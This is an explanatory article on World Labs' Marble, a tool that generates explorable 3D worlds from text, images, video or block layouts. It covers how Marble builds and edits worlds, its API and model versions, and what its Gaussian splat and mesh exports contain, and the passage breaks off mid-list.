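# Marble, World Labs' product for generating 3D worlds

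## What Marble is

Marble is a web-based tool that turns text, pictures, video or a rough 3D layout into a 3D environment that users can explore, edit and download. It is the first product of World Labs, a company that the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded in early 2024 with Justin Johnson, Christoph Lassner and Ben Mildenhall. The company opened Marble to the public on 12 November 2025.

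The artist and filmmaker Wilfred Lee used it to build a house out of still pictures. Lee chose images of domestic scenes (a bedroom, a kitchen, a hallway) and gave them to Marble, which turned each one into a room that a visitor can walk through. Lee then joined the rooms together and added sound. World Labs' *From Stillness to Space* (2025) puts the finished work, *Memory House*, at 30 rooms. (The headline credits a single image with all of this. The account under it describes a series of pictures that went through Marble one at a time, which is a more modest claim.)

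A user can also download such a room as files. In a tutorial for its robot simulator, Isaac Sim, NVIDIA starts from a ready-made kitchen in Marble's public gallery. The user moves around it with keyboard and mouse, then downloads two files. One stores the kitchen's appearance as millions of Gaussian splats, which are soft, semitransparent coloured blobs in 3D space. The other stores a triangle mesh, a surface built from connected triangles, which is the standard 3D format of game engines and design software. This one is a coarse collider mesh, which usually stays invisible and marks the solid surfaces for a physics engine. A robot needs both files because the splats alone are not solid. In the tutorial, a test cube passed through them until the user added the mesh.

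World Labs calls each of these environments a world, and a world includes more than the picture it came from. A photograph of a kitchen shows one side of the room, so Marble has to invent a plausible version of the rest. In a hands-on trial for *Marble Turns An Image Into A WebXR Volumetric Scene In Minutes*, UploadVR gave Marble one photograph of a virtual-reality demonstration room from 2014. The parts shown in the photograph came out fairly detailed, but Marble made up everything behind the camera. With more pictures, it has less to invent.

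### Stored worlds and generated frames

A Marble world is persistent, meaning it is stored as fixed 3D data, so a place looks the same whenever the viewer returns to it. To show the world, the viewing software takes a camera pose (the position and direction from which to draw an image) and computes the image from the stored splats.

Many other systems called "world models" are frame generators, which produce each image as the user moves and leave no 3D file behind. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is the best-known example. According to TechTalks' *World Labs lays out its vision for world models*, any consistency in a Genie 3 world comes from the model's training, since no underlying 3D structure enforces it.

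World Labs has also built a frame generator, *RTFM* (2025), which attaches a camera pose to every frame it produces. To draw a new view, it retrieves the frames it made nearby and uses them as context. The company calls the result persistent, and it may well be in the everyday sense that the room behind the user should still be there when they turn around. But the user can't export that room to a game engine. RTFM also needs a data-centre graphics chip for as long as someone is looking, whereas a finished Marble world runs in the user's own browser.

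The stored format also has a drawback. In the same post, World Labs argued that hand-designed 3D representations, including splats and meshes, "do not trivially scale to more data and compute", while a network trained on video learns reflections and shadows just from enough examples. The company published this argument against Marble's kind of output a month before it launched Marble, and it has pursued both approaches since.

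### Renderers, simulators and planners

A world model, in the broad sense, is an AI system that represents an environment well enough to show it, simulate it or plan actions in it. TechTalks pointed out that the term also refers to the internal predictor that an AI agent uses to anticipate what will happen around it, which is quite different from Marble. Meta's JEPA models are predictors of this kind.

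*A Functional Taxonomy of World Models*, which Li and World Labs published in June 2026, classifies world models by what they output. It starts from a loop familiar from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent's action changes the state of the world, a complete description of every object at that moment, including its position, velocity and other properties. The agent never has access to the state itself. It receives only observations, such as the pixels of a camera image, and uses them to choose its next action.

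A renderer outputs observations that should look right to a human viewer. World Labs puts video models, Genie 3 and its own RTFM in this category. The buildings in a generated drone shot can look flawless from above but turn out to be malformed when someone tries to drive between them. A simulator outputs state, which means geometry that is still sound when inspected closely and physics that a computer program can calculate with. Architects and robots in training need this. A planner takes an observation and a goal and outputs the actions a robot should take next.

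World Labs' description of Marble as its "first move" into simulation is only partly right by the post's own definition of state. World Labs bases the description on one model producing both splats for viewing and collision meshes for a physics engine. But a Marble kitchen records only where the surfaces are and how they look. It has no velocities or weights, and its drawers don't open. World Labs' *Scaling Robotic Simulation with Marble* (2025) describes how the robotics researcher Abhishek Joshi steered a simulated robot arm through a task in a Marble kitchen. Marble supplied the static room, other tools supplied the robot, pan, boxes, microwave and trash can, and a separate physics engine, MuJoCo, ran the simulation. Working doors and drawers were among the things to try next.

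Another gap is that generated worlds can come out at the wrong scale. NVIDIA's tutorial doubles the size of its kitchen, judged by eye against a one-metre cube, to make the stove and cabinets roughly life-size. The taxonomy warns that AI-generated geometry can look correct at the wrong scale and so produce nonsensical physics.

Marble does a renderer's job and the geometric part of a simulator's job for static scenes, but it does no planning. World Labs has been open about these limits. Its launch post described interaction with generated worlds as a future capability, and *What Comes After ChatGPT?* (Li, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) named physics as what current world models lack.

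### From demonstration to product

World Labs demonstrated the first public version, which had no product name, on 2 December 2024. Its *Generating Worlds* (2024) presented scenes that the system had made from single images, which visitors could explore in a web browser. Entrepreneur's *‘Something Previously Impossible’* quoted the company as saying that it worked in 3D because this "improves control and consistency" compared with generating flat images or video. The scenes stayed the same when a visitor looked away and back, as Maginative's *World Labs' AI System Can Generate a 3D World from an Image* reported, and visitors could change the lighting or try camera effects such as a dolly zoom. But The Decoder's *AI startup creates walkable 3D worlds from single photos, with limitations* described significant technical constraints in the system at that time.

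World Labs introduced the name Marble with a limited beta on 16 September 2025. Users with access could now make worlds from text or their own images and export them as splats for use in other software. World Labs' *Generating Bigger and Better Worlds* (2025) described the new worlds as larger, more varied in style and cleaner in geometry than the company's earlier results. It supported this with examples and user quotations but no measurements. TechTalks had early access and got uneven results. Marble extended a photograph of an office with convincing tables and conference rooms beyond the frame, but the world it made from an illustration of a fantasy tavern was grainy and full of errors. The beta generated only places, because the model wasn't designed for people or animals.

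What the public launch of 12 November 2025 mostly added was control. A user with one picture has to accept whatever Marble invents for the rest of the room. World Labs' *Marble* (2025) introduced several ways around that:

- prompts made of several images or a short video, so that the user decides what the back wall looks like as well as the front;
- Chisel, a tool for setting out a scene in simple 3D shapes, which the model then fills with detail;
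- editing, from removing one object to restyling the whole room;
- expanding a world at its edges, and joining several worlds into a bigger one.

The launch also added triangle meshes to the export formats, which is important because most professional 3D software expects them. SiliconANGLE's *World Labs launches Marble, a commercial world model* (2025) described Marble as the company's first commercial world model.

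World Labs has since given Marble a programming interface, the World API (January 2026), and introduced a successor model, Atlas. Atlas will power future versions of Marble, according to World Labs' *Atlas* (2026).

### Li's case for spatial intelligence

Two days before the launch, Li published *From Words to Worlds*, an essay that explains the reasoning behind the company's work. Li argued that language models are "wordsmiths in the dark" that write fluently about a world they don't understand. They lack spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive, imagine and act in three-dimensional space. People use it to park a car or catch a set of keys. Li says it has also contributed to scientific discoveries, citing Watson and Crick, who worked out the structure of DNA by moving metal plates and wire around until the pieces fitted.

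As evidence, Li wrote in the essay that the leading models of November 2025 that handle both text and images rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size. Li added that they couldn't find their way through mazes or predict basic physics, and that generated video often lost coherence within seconds. Li partly blames the design of most such models, which chop their input into one- or two-dimensional sequences. According to Li, this makes it needlessly hard to count the chairs in a short video or remember what a room looked like an hour ago.

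Li's remedy is a world model that can generate worlds with consistent appearance, geometry and physics, accept many kinds of input, and predict what happens after a given action. Li expects the first uses to be in creative tools, followed by robotics, where simulated worlds could supply scarce training data, and later science, medicine and education. The essay presents Marble as a first step, which seems fair by the essay's own criteria. Marble accepts many kinds of input and generates consistent geometry, but it does not take an action and return the next state.

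Li's argument doesn't fully make the case for Marble, though. She complains that AI systems understand space poorly. Marble can produce a convincing room, which is some evidence of spatial knowledge, but users can't ask it how far the stove is from the door and get an answer. It's also an open question whether spatial understanding requires explicit 3D output. Li acknowledges that researchers disagree about this and takes the middle position that a universal world model must at least be able to produce an explicit state for the uses that need one. Game studios and robotics laboratories do need one. This practical need supports Marble better than the larger thesis about intelligence does, and it would remain even if the thesis were wrong.

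### What kinds of evidence exist

Most published information about Marble comes from World Labs, whose claims about the product's quality are advertising. However, the company's documentation is the best authority on which inputs Marble takes, which files it returns, and roughly how long a world takes to make (about five minutes, according to World Labs). The company is also believable when it admits a weakness, as when its *Image prompt tips* advises users to avoid pictures of people and animals.

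Project reports such as *Memory House* and the robot kitchen show that Marble can be used in these ways. They don't show how many attempts failed first, or whether another tool would have worked as well. According to the robotics report, Marble cut the time spent preparing environments by over 90%, but the report gives no measurement method, so readers can't check whether the figure is right.

Only a controlled test, which gives several systems the same input and scores the results by a measure fixed in advance, can show how well Marble performs. Many comparisons don't meet this standard. UploadVR's reviewer, working from one photograph, judged Marble's output noticeably worse than that of two systems that build scenes from hundreds of images. *WorldGen* (2025), a paper from Meta about a competing system, gave Marble a view of its own "medieval village" scene and compared the results by eye.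 These comparisons are informative but don't support a ranking. The $1 billion that World Labs (2026) raised in February 2026 and AMD's agreement that September to buy the company show what investors and a chipmaker expect from the technology, rather than how well it performs.

Anyone reporting a test of Marble also has to specify which version they used. *From Video to Digital Twin* (November 2026) found two ways to access Marble on the company's platform. A request to the original Marble returns a finished world, but it needed a "Marble v1" key that the study's account didn't have. The study used the other route, a "Marble 2" interface for developers with separate functions for estimating camera poses and generating new views. The step meant to fill in unseen space failed in both attempts. That result is weak evidence about the product Lee used a year earlier.

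## How Marble makes and edits a world

Marble first makes a panorama, a single picture that covers every direction from one point, and then turns it into a 3D world. World Labs' *World generation examples*, a page of sample requests for programmers, gives this order for text prompts and ordinary images. World Labs' published time estimates also include a panorama step for sets of images, videos and 3D layouts. The inputs are different ways of filling in the panorama, and most edits change it before Marble rebuilds the world.

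Nearly all the evidence on how Marble makes and edits worlds comes from World Labs' own posts and documentation. These contain little detail on how Marble turns inputs into outputs and no measurements of the quality of the results.

### What each input fixes

Of the inputs Marble accepts, a text prompt specifies the least about the world. One prompt in World Labs' launch post asks for a lived-in hobbit kitchen with woven baskets, copper kettles and pale-blue daylight. It describes what belongs in the room and how the light should look, but Marble has to make up where everything stands, how large the room is and what is outside the window. Marble also rewrites the prompt before generating the world, unless the user turns this off. *Marble by World Labs*, a guide from Scenario, a platform that offers Marble to its customers, describes the rewriting as usually helpful.

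A single image determines one view of the world, including its style and lighting, but not what lies outside the frame or behind objects. The user can add text to guide how Marble fills in those parts. If they don't, Marble writes its own caption for the image. World Labs recommends images of at least 1,024 by 1,024 pixels that show floors, walls or open ground. Extreme close-ups, logos and abstract pictures show too little space for the model to work with, and a border around the image can appear in the 3D world as a flat patch. The image doesn't have to be a photograph, and World Labs suggests making one in an image generator so the user can settle on a picture before waiting for a world.

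A user with several images can choose between two modes. The first, direction control, accepts up to four images, and the user labels each one front, back, left or right. (In the World API, the label is an azimuth, a horizontal angle in degrees, with 0 for front, 90 for right, 180 for back and 270 for left.) The images don't need to overlap or even show the same place. A user could put a library in front and a forest behind, and Marble would generate whatever joins them.

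The other mode, Auto Layout, takes up to eight images of one real place and works out how they fit together. The images should have the same resolution and proportions, and some overlap. World Labs recommends this mode for quick copies of existing spaces. Marble still invents the parts that the images don't show, such as the space behind a closed door or at the top of a staircase, and World Labs warns that these won't match the real floor plan. At launch the company described such worlds more carefully, as "inspired by real-world spaces". None of the output files that World Labs lists marks which parts of a world come from the images and which are invented.

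If the user supplies a panorama, it sets the view in every direction from one point, and Marble skips its own panorama step. The file has to be equirectangular, meaning it maps the whole sphere around the camera onto a rectangle, 360 degrees across and 180 degrees from top to bottom, so its width has to be exactly twice its height. Phone panoramas often fail because they miss the ceiling and the floor. If the left and right edges don't meet, the world gets a visible seam.

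A panorama leaves Marble less to invent than any other single picture could. But it doesn't show hidden surfaces, such as the back of a sofa, and because it is flat, Marble still has to estimate how far away everything is. World Labs' *Creating worlds from panoramic images* overstates this by crediting panoramas with "complete spatial information".

A video can show a space from more than one position, which gives the model some evidence about depth. World Labs asks for a short clip (under 100 MB) of a static space, filmed in one take while turning the camera through 180 to 360 degrees. Marble takes about two minutes to make a panorama from a video, compared with about 30 seconds from text or one image, and it generates whatever the camera missed. World Labs attributes most artifacts in these worlds to the source video. This may well be true, since motion blur is a problem for any method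 of this kind, but the company has an interest in that explanation and gives no figures to support it.

The remaining input is a coarse 3D layout, which the user makes in Chisel. The layout sets where the walls and large objects go, and a text prompt describes the materials, decoration and light.

### Chisel: structure from blocks, style from text

Pictures are a clumsy way to specify a floor plan. A user who wants the kitchen counter in the middle of the room, and twice as long, would have to find or make a picture that shows exactly that. For such cases World Labs offers Chisel, which it launched as an experimental mode for advanced users. World Labs' *Chisel basics* gives the procedure:

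1. The user draws the outline of a room with a wall tool, closes it, sets the height of the walls and adds doorways.
2. For large objects, the user adds simple shapes or imports existing 3D models, then moves and scales them.
3. The user places a "panorama camera" at the point from which Marble should generate the view, and sets its height and direction.
4. The user types a description, such as "modern kitchen", and starts the generation.

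The blocks determine the structure of the world and the text determines its style, so the user can change one and keep the other. World Labs' launch post shows worlds made from the same arrangement of blocks with different prompts, including one for a Scandinavian guesthouse bedroom with views of glaciers. If the blocks formed a rectangular room with a large opening in one wall and a long, low box opposite, the guesthouse prompt would probably turn the box into a bed and the opening into a window with ice outside.

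The same blocks could be combined with another prompt from the post, for a modern art museum with wooden flooring, colourful paintings and curving sculptures. The box might become a bench, and the opening might lead to the next gallery, but the walls, the opening and the bulk of the box should stay where they were. This pairing is hypothetical, but it is the kind of swap that Chisel is for. An imported model, such as a plain chair, also takes on the style of the prompt, so it may not necessarily keep its own colours and materials.

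The World API has a function that does something similar more explicitly. According to World Labs' *OpenAPI spec*, the formal description of the interface, this function takes a text prompt and a depth panorama, in which each pixel records a distance instead of a colour. It returns a colour panorama. One of the accepted file types stores each distance as a number between 0 and 1, so the request must also include the nearest and farthest distances (0.1 and 100 in World Labs' example). Without them, a mid-grey pixel could represent part of a table or a mountain.

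Chisel on the web probably works through a depth panorama too. World Labs doesn't state this outright, but a panorama camera among grey blocks can record little except distances, and the company's sample program for the depth function has "chisel" in its name. If so, the camera's position matters, because a box hidden from the camera behind a wall wouldn't appear in the depth panorama, and nothing in the panorama would lead Marble to put anything there.

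It is unclear how closely Marble keeps to the blocks. In the launch post, World Labs describes the coarse scene as determining the structure, but in the specification for the depth function it writes more cautiously that the textures "loosely adhere to that geometry". Small deviations hardly matter for a fantasy castle, but an architect would want to know whether a wall can move by two centimetres or twenty, and World Labs has not published any measurements of this.

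### One request, from prompt to finished world

The World API documentation shows the order of events more clearly than the web page does. The example in World Labs' *Quickstart* is a request for "A mystical forest with glowing mushrooms".

The user's program sends a short message with the name of the model (Marble 1.1), the type of prompt (text) and the prompt itself. Only the prompt is required. World Labs' *Generate a world*, the reference page for this request, lists the optional settings. The user can choose a different model, give the world a title and up to ten tags, and decide who may see it (worlds are private by default). Of these, only the model affects what Marble generates. The user can also set a seed, a whole number that controls the model's random choices.

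People normally use a seed to get the same result twice. World Labs says the seed in the depth function is for "reproducible generation", but it doesn't say this about the seed for worlds, so reusing that seed may not produce the same forest again. Marble also has no setting for the size of the forest or the position of the mushrooms. With a text prompt, the user can influence those only through the wording.

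The API first returns an identification number for the job, which the program uses to check periodically whether the world is finished. Marble then makes the panorama and generates the world from it, which takes about five minutes in total.

World Labs estimates that a draft, which is a light 3D preview, takes about 20 seconds, on top of about 30 seconds for the panorama. Only a draft comes close to the speed promised in the company's *Announcing the World API* (2026), which told architects that their early ideas would become explorable environments "in seconds".

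When the job has finished, the program receives links to the following files:

- the panorama;
- the splats in three sizes (100,000, 500,000 and full resolution);
- a collider mesh;
- a thumbnail image.

The answer also contains a caption and two numbers for converting the world to real-world scale and placing its floor at height zero. The program has to request a detailed mesh separately, and Marble takes about an hour to make one.

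In the sample answer, the user asked for a mystical forest with glowing mushrooms, but the record of the finished world contains a rewritten prompt that begins "The scene is a fantastical forest". Anyone who wants to repeat a result, or compare Marble with another system on the same prompt, should therefore keep the rewritten text or turn the rewriting off.

An ordinary account can start about three worlds a minute and 60 an hour, according to World Labs' *Rate limits*. Accounts with special approval can start about 30 worlds a minute, or 90 drafts. These limits hardly affect an artist, but a robotics laboratory that wants a thousand different kitchens would need about 17 hours on an ordinary account.

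### Editing the panorama

World Labs' *Create & edit* divides making a world into a panorama, an optional round of edits, a draft and the final world. On the web page, the user can pause between these steps to make changes.

To turn all the counters in a kitchen into black granite, an example from the launch post, the user opens the panorama, types the change into the prompt box and applies it to the whole picture. World Labs calls this a global edit, and it also suits changes of lighting, colour or style. For a local edit, the user first outlines one area, such as a single cupboard, and then describes the change to make inside it. The user can also upload reference images to show Marble a particular lamp or tile.

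Either kind of edit takes about 20 seconds and produces a new panorama, keeping the old one as an earlier version. The user can then ask for a draft to check the 3D shape of the room. If something looks wrong, they can edit the panorama again. They don't need to generate the full world, which takes five minutes, until they are satisfied with the draft.

World Labs warns in *Pano edit* that a local edit may slightly alter the surroundings of the selected area so that the change blends in. The tool edits only one area at a time, so a user who wants several changes has to make them one after another, each on top of the previous result. The small side effects could add up over a long series of edits, though World Labs doesn't discuss this.

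All of these edits change the panorama rather than the finished 3D world, so Marble has to generate a new world even to remove one chair. The documentation contains no guarantee that the rest of the room will stay the same, including surfaces the panorama doesn't show. A game designer who has already placed characters in the first version would have to check their positions again. Because users select areas in the panorama, they can't directly select anything hidden from its viewpoint, such as the far side of a kitchen island.

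Users who like a world but not every detail of it can also ask for variations. World Labs' *Edit worlds* describes these as alternative versions that keep the core elements and style.

### Expanding and joining worlds

A world made from a single panorama is usually sharpest near the middle. World Labs says that the back of a table or the far corner of a room can be less sharp, and that some regions break down into artifacts. It offers expansion both to improve these areas and to make the world larger.

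To expand a world, the user walks to a place where it ends or becomes blurry, such as a doorway, finds a good view of the missing part and presses a button. Marble then takes about five minutes to generate new content for that region and connect it to the existing world. A warning appears if the chosen spot is too close to existing content or too far out. World Labs suggests, for example, extending a bedroom into a bathroom or a courtyard into the street beyond it.

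The tool has some firm limits. According to World Labs, a user can expand a world only once. Someone who wants to grow it in two directions has to make two separate expansions of the original and stitch the results together. Worlds can't grow upwards or downwards either. (The same page lists adding floors to a building among the common uses, which is hard to square with this.)

For anything much larger, users need the composer, which joins separate worlds. World Labs' launch post shows a long train that someone assembled this way. Most of the work is manual. In World Labs' *Studio compose*, the company explains how to build a house:

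1. Generate each room as its own world.
2. Add the rooms to an empty 3D workspace, then move, rotate and scale them until they match the floor plan.
3. Bring the floors to the same height and let neighbouring rooms overlap at a shared wall or doorway.
4. Brush away the splats that are in the way, and walk through the joins to test them.

Marble can't read the floor plan, so World Labs advises users to keep it open beside the composer as a visual reference. Placing the rooms of a house on the scale of Lee's 30-room *Memory House* this way would take a lot of patience. The company also advises users to match the lighting between rooms, but the controls it lists are for position, rotation, scale and background colour. To fix mismatched lighting, a user would presumably have to go back and edit a panorama.

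At launch, World Labs said a composition could contain an unlimited number of worlds, but the composer's documentation shows a counter with a limit of two million splats, which four 500,000-splat worlds would reach. The limit may have changed since. In the *Release notes* entry for 20 November 2025, World Labs announced support for significantly larger compositions, using a method that adjusts the level of detail as it draws the scene. Since January 2026, users have also been able to import meshes into the composer, so they can combine a generated room with objects from elsewhere.

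### Marble 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1 Plus

World Labs now offers four versions of the model behind Marble. According to its release notes, it added Marble 1.1 and Marble 1.1 Plus on 2 April 2026 and renamed the existing standard and draft models Marble 1.0 and Marble 1.0 Draft. Reviews and tests from before April 2026 are therefore about 1.0 or its draft version, even though they just call it Marble. World Labs' *Models* describes the options as follows.

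| Model | Intended use | Size of the world | Credits per world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marble 1.0 Draft | Trying out ideas and prompts quickly | Standard | 150 |
| Marble 1.0 | Continuing older work | Standard | 1,500 |
| Marble 1.1 | The normal starting point | Standard | 1,500 |
| Marble 1.1 Plus | The largest worlds | Grows automatically | 1,500 to 3,000 |

By World Labs' time estimates, the draft model is roughly 15 times as fast as the others, at a tenth of the price.

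The difference between 1.0 and 1.1 is quality, but the evidence for it is thin. World Labs writes only that 1.1 has "improved quality". Zuo's *Marble 1.1*, a launch notice on the website Product Hunt, lists better lighting, sharper contrast and fewer visual artifacts. Neither gives measurements or matched examples. The claim is plausible, since companies rarely make a worse model their default, but the size of the improvement is unclear.

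Marble 1.1 Plus automatically adds space during generation when a scene needs it. Earlier models filled a fixed amount of space, Rubloff reported in *World Labs Releases Marble 1.1 and Marble 1.1 Plus* for the trade site Radiancefields.com. A meadow would get about the same volume as a bathroom, and the user had to expand the meadow by hand. World Labs recommends Marble 1.1 Plus for outdoor scenes and larger interiors.

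The release notes confirm the new models but don't explain how the extra space works. An earlier version of World Labs' model page stated that 1.1 Plus could generate up to five "dynamic cubes" at 300 credits each. The current version doesn't mention cubes and lists only a variable cost of 0 to 1,500 credits, which has the same maximum. The old wording suggests that the model extends a world in box-shaped blocks, perhaps all the same size, but this is an inference from a billing term. World Labs has not published the dimensions of a cube or the rule for adding one.

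The user gives up some control in exchange for the larger world. The API has no setting for a maximum size, and World Labs' *Frequently asked questions* confirms that the system determines the extra cost during generation, so a user can't know in advance whether a world will cost 1,500 credits or twice as much. They also can't use the expansion tool on it afterwards. If 1.1 Plus extends the meadow to the north and the user wanted the south, they have to generate a new world or join another one to it in the composer.

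### What World Labs has not disclosed

World Labs has not disclosed Marble's architecture or training data, though it has published more about Atlas, its next model. The company calls Marble a multimodal world model, meaning that it accepts several kinds of input. Outsiders can infer a few things about how Marble is built from its inputs, its outputs and details in the documentation, but some of these inferences are much safer than others.

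The panorama and the 3D world probably come from separate models. Users can skip panorama generation by supplying their own, and the depth function stops after the panorama without making a world. World Labs also seems to update the two on separate schedules. According to the release notes, it upgraded panorama editing to a newer model on 5 December 2025 and raised the price from 50 to 150 credits, and the entry lists no change to world generation.

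World Labs doesn't name the editing model, and it may not be the company's own. In the documentation for the editing workflow, the button that applies a change has a banana icon, which is only a hint that the model is Google's image-editing model, widely known as Nano Banana.

Local edits probably work by inpainting, a standard technique in which a model fills in a masked part of a picture to match the rest. The World Labs specification includes a prompt type that consists of a panorama and a mask. Programs can't use it to request a world, but it can appear in the record of an existing world. The simplest explanation is that the outline a user draws in the editor becomes the mask.

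The rewritten prompts are weaker evidence about training. The rewritten forest prompt begins with "The scene is a", as do two of World Labs' sample prompts for the depth function. Both samples also end with the odd sentence "The 360 scene is faultless." The panorama model may have been trained on pictures with captions in this form, including a closing remark about quality, and so may respond best to similar prompts. Or someone at World Labs may have noticed that the sentence helps and kept it.

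Marble apparently generates a world in arbitrary units, then estimates its size in metres in a separate step. According to the specification, worlds made before December 2025 predate "metric-scale estimation", and in newer worlds a scale factor of exactly 1.0 means that the system couldn't work out the scale.

Turning the panorama into 3D distinguishes Marble from an image generator, but it is also the step outsiders can infer the least about. The model might estimate the depth of every pixel and then fill the gaps behind objects, generate many more pictures of the room from other positions and fit splats to all of them, or produce the splats directly. World Labs has said that Marble generates more complete 3D structures than depth maps or point clouds do, according to *Generated, Editable Virtual Spaces*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That is evidence against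 a method that only assigns depths to the visible pixels, but all three of these methods would do more than that. Blurry corners and a five-minute wait are also consistent with all three.

The training data are even harder to guess. Marble can produce a photorealistic courtyard and a pastel anime library, so World Labs presumably trained it, or the image model that runs before it, on pictures in many styles. Nobody outside the company can tell from the results where those pictures came from, whether the training also used 3D scans or scenes from game engines, or whether the owners of the material agreed to its use.

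## What a downloaded world contains

Anyone with a paid plan can download a finished Marble world and open it in other software. Users on the free plan can make worlds but not export them, according to World Labs' *Exporting from Marble*. The file formats are public, unlike Marble's architecture, so outsiders can check what a world contains.

### What one splat stores

Gaussian splats are older than Marble. *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (2023) presented them as a way to rebuild a real, motionless scene from a set of photographs. Marble uses the same kind of blob for scenes that may never have existed. Each splat has five properties:

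- a position, meaning the x, y and z coordinates of its centre;
- a size along each of three axes, so it can be a ball, a flat disc or a needle;
- a rotation;
- an opacity between 0 (invisible) and 1 (solid);
- a colour.

A splat is densest at its centre and fades outwards along a bell curve, or Gaussian, so it has no edge. Thin things need few splats, because a single stretched one can cover a good part of a chair leg.

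A splat can store a colour that changes with viewing direction, which helps it imitate effects like the highlight that slides across a copper kettle as the viewer walks past. It does this with spherical harmonics, a standard set of functions on the sphere. *When 3D Gaussian Splatting Recovers Real Surfaces* (2026) explains that degree 0 gives one colour from every side, while higher degrees use more functions and allow sharper changes as the camera moves. Degree 3 is a common choice and takes 48 numbers per splat instead of three, according to *GS-NFS* (2026), a paper on streaming splats over networks.

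None of these properties identifies the object a splat belongs to. The kettle in a Marble kitchen is just the few thousand splats that lie where the kettle appears.

### How software computes a pixel

To draw the kitchen, the viewing software projects each splat onto the screen as a soft ellipse. Many ellipses overlap at each pixel. For each one, the software multiplies the splat's stored opacity by the height of its bell curve at that pixel, as a fraction of the curve's peak. A splat with a stored opacity of 0.82, seen one standard deviation from its centre, has an effective opacity of about 0.82 × 0.61 = 0.5.

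The software then blends the colours in order of depth. *WorldAct* (2026), a paper on splitting generated worlds into objects, gives the standard formula:

C = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ ∏ⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (1 − αⱼ)

C is the final colour of the pixel, cᵢ is the colour of splat i, and αᵢ is its effective opacity, with splat 1 nearest to the camera. The product at the end is the share of light that gets past everything in front of splat i. For three splats, the formula becomes:

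C = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)

Suppose the viewer looks through a green glass jar at a copper pan in front of a white wall, and the jar, pan and wall each contribute one splat to the pixel. Colours are red, green and blue values from 0 to 1.

| Splat | Colour | α | Light getting past the splats in front | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green glass | 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 |
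| Copper | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.24, 0.12, 0.06 |
| White wall | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 |
| Sum | | | | 0.98 | 0.52, 0.60, 0.44 |

The pixel comes out a dull green. The remaining 2% of the weight would go to whatever lies behind the wall.

The order matters. With the copper in front of the glass, the same three splats give 0.70, 0.54, 0.38, which is tan. The software therefore has to sort the splats again whenever the camera moves far enough to change their order, and with two million splats this is a large part of the work. (Spark, World Labs' own renderer, starts from the back and paints forwards, which gives the same colour.)

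### The files and their sizes

World Labs offers each world's splats in a full version of about 2 million and a light version of about 500,000. The company says it has tuned the light files to look as much like the full ones as possible. Both versions come in PLY and SPZ formats. The table lists these files and the other exports. Its splat sizes are estimates, because World Labs publishes sizes for some of the meshes but not for the splats.

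| Export | Contents | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPZ, full | About 2 million splats, compressed | 30–90 MB (estimate) |
| SPZ, light | About 500,000 splats, compressed | 8–23 MB (estimate) |
| PLY, full | About 2 million splats, uncompressed | 112–472 MB (estimate) |
| PLY, light | About 500,000 splats, uncompressed | 28–118 MB (estimate) |
| Collider mesh | 100,000–200,000 triangles | 3–4 MB |
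| High-quality mesh, textured | About 600,000 triangles with image textures | 100–200 MB |
| High-quality mesh, vertex-coloured | About 1 million triangles with a colour at each corner | Not published |
| Panorama | 2,560 × 1,280 pixels | Not published |
| Video | An MP4 of a camera path | Depends on length and settings |

The PLY estimate comes from counting the numbers stored for each splat, at four bytes each. A splat with a fixed colour needs three numbers for position, three for size, four for rotation, one for opacity and three for colour, which makes 14 numbers or 56 bytes. With degree-3 colour, the total is 59 numbers or 236 bytes, which matches the 236 MB that *GS-NFS* gives for a million splats. World Labs doesn't specify which degree Marble's files use, so two million splats could take from 112 to 472 MB.

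SPZ is an open format from Niantic Labs that stores the same properties less precisely. Niantic Labs' *spz* specifies nine bytes for position instead of 12, three each for size and rotation, one for opacity and three for fixed colour. That is 19 bytes per splat, or 64 with degree-3 colour, so two million splats would take 38 to 128 MB before the file is compressed with gzip, a general-purpose compressor.

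How much gzip saves depends on the scene. Niantic Spatial's *SPZ 4 is here* lists five test scenes whose files in the older SPZ versions work out at 15 to 46 bytes per splat, and the estimates in the table use this range. World Labs' *Streaming 3DGS worlds on the web* (2026) gives a size of 200 to 250 MB for ten million splats with degree-3 colour. At that rate, a full Marble world with degree-3 colour would be about 40 to 50 MB. The best single guess is probably near 40 MB.

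SPZ also has several versions, and not every program can read all of them. Since 11 December 2025, Marble's Studio has exported version 2 by default, with version 3 as an option. Niantic Spatial has since released version 4, which older programs reject as an unknown format. The company's free online converter writes only version 4, so running a Marble file through it could produce a smaller file that the user's 3D software won't open.

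### Why splats look better than meshes

World Labs calls splats the highest-fidelity form of a Marble world. A mesh is made of hard, flat triangles, which suit walls and tabletops but not leaves, fur or steam on a window. Splats can be soft and partly transparent, and any number of them can overlap. They can also show a highlight that moves across a kettle as the viewer moves, if the file stores how colour changes with viewing angle.

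*WorldGen*, Meta's paper about a competing system that produces meshes, names photorealism as Marble's biggest advantage over that system. The paper argues that meshes are more useful for games because they draw much faster, work in standard engines and let artists move one object at a time. It describes splats as "orders of magnitude slower" than well-optimised meshes but gives no timings for the comparison.

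The complaint about software applies less now. Blender 5.3 and Epic's Unreal Editor for Fortnite can both import PLY and SPZ splats directly, according to November 2026 news items that appear beside *World Labs Unveils New Model, Marble* and Rubloff's *Polycam adds drag and drop .ply Viewer for Gaussian Splatting*. The Fortnite editor's splats also run on mobile devices. The other objections are to the representation itself, so better import tools don't resolve them.

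### Light, objects and solid surfaces

A splat's colour already includes the light. If a patch of the kitchen floor is bright because the sun falls on it through the window, the file just stores bright floor-coloured splats. Nothing in it separates the colour of the tiles from the sunlight. An artist who wants the same kitchen at night can darken everything, but the sunny patch will still be there, only dimmer. Meshes are easier because a lighting engine can calculate how new light falls on a definite surface. But a texture taken from a sunlit scene will presumably have the sun in it too, so even Marble's meshes need some cleaning up. (World Labs offers tools for relighting splats with Atlas, its next model.)

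Editing is difficult for a related reason. To move a chair, software first has to decide which splats belong to it, and then fill the hole that it leaves in the floor and wall. *WorldSculpt* (2026) shows how much work this takes. As a proof of concept, its researchers converted one Marble world into separate object meshes:

1. They rendered a sequence of pictures along a camera path through the splats.
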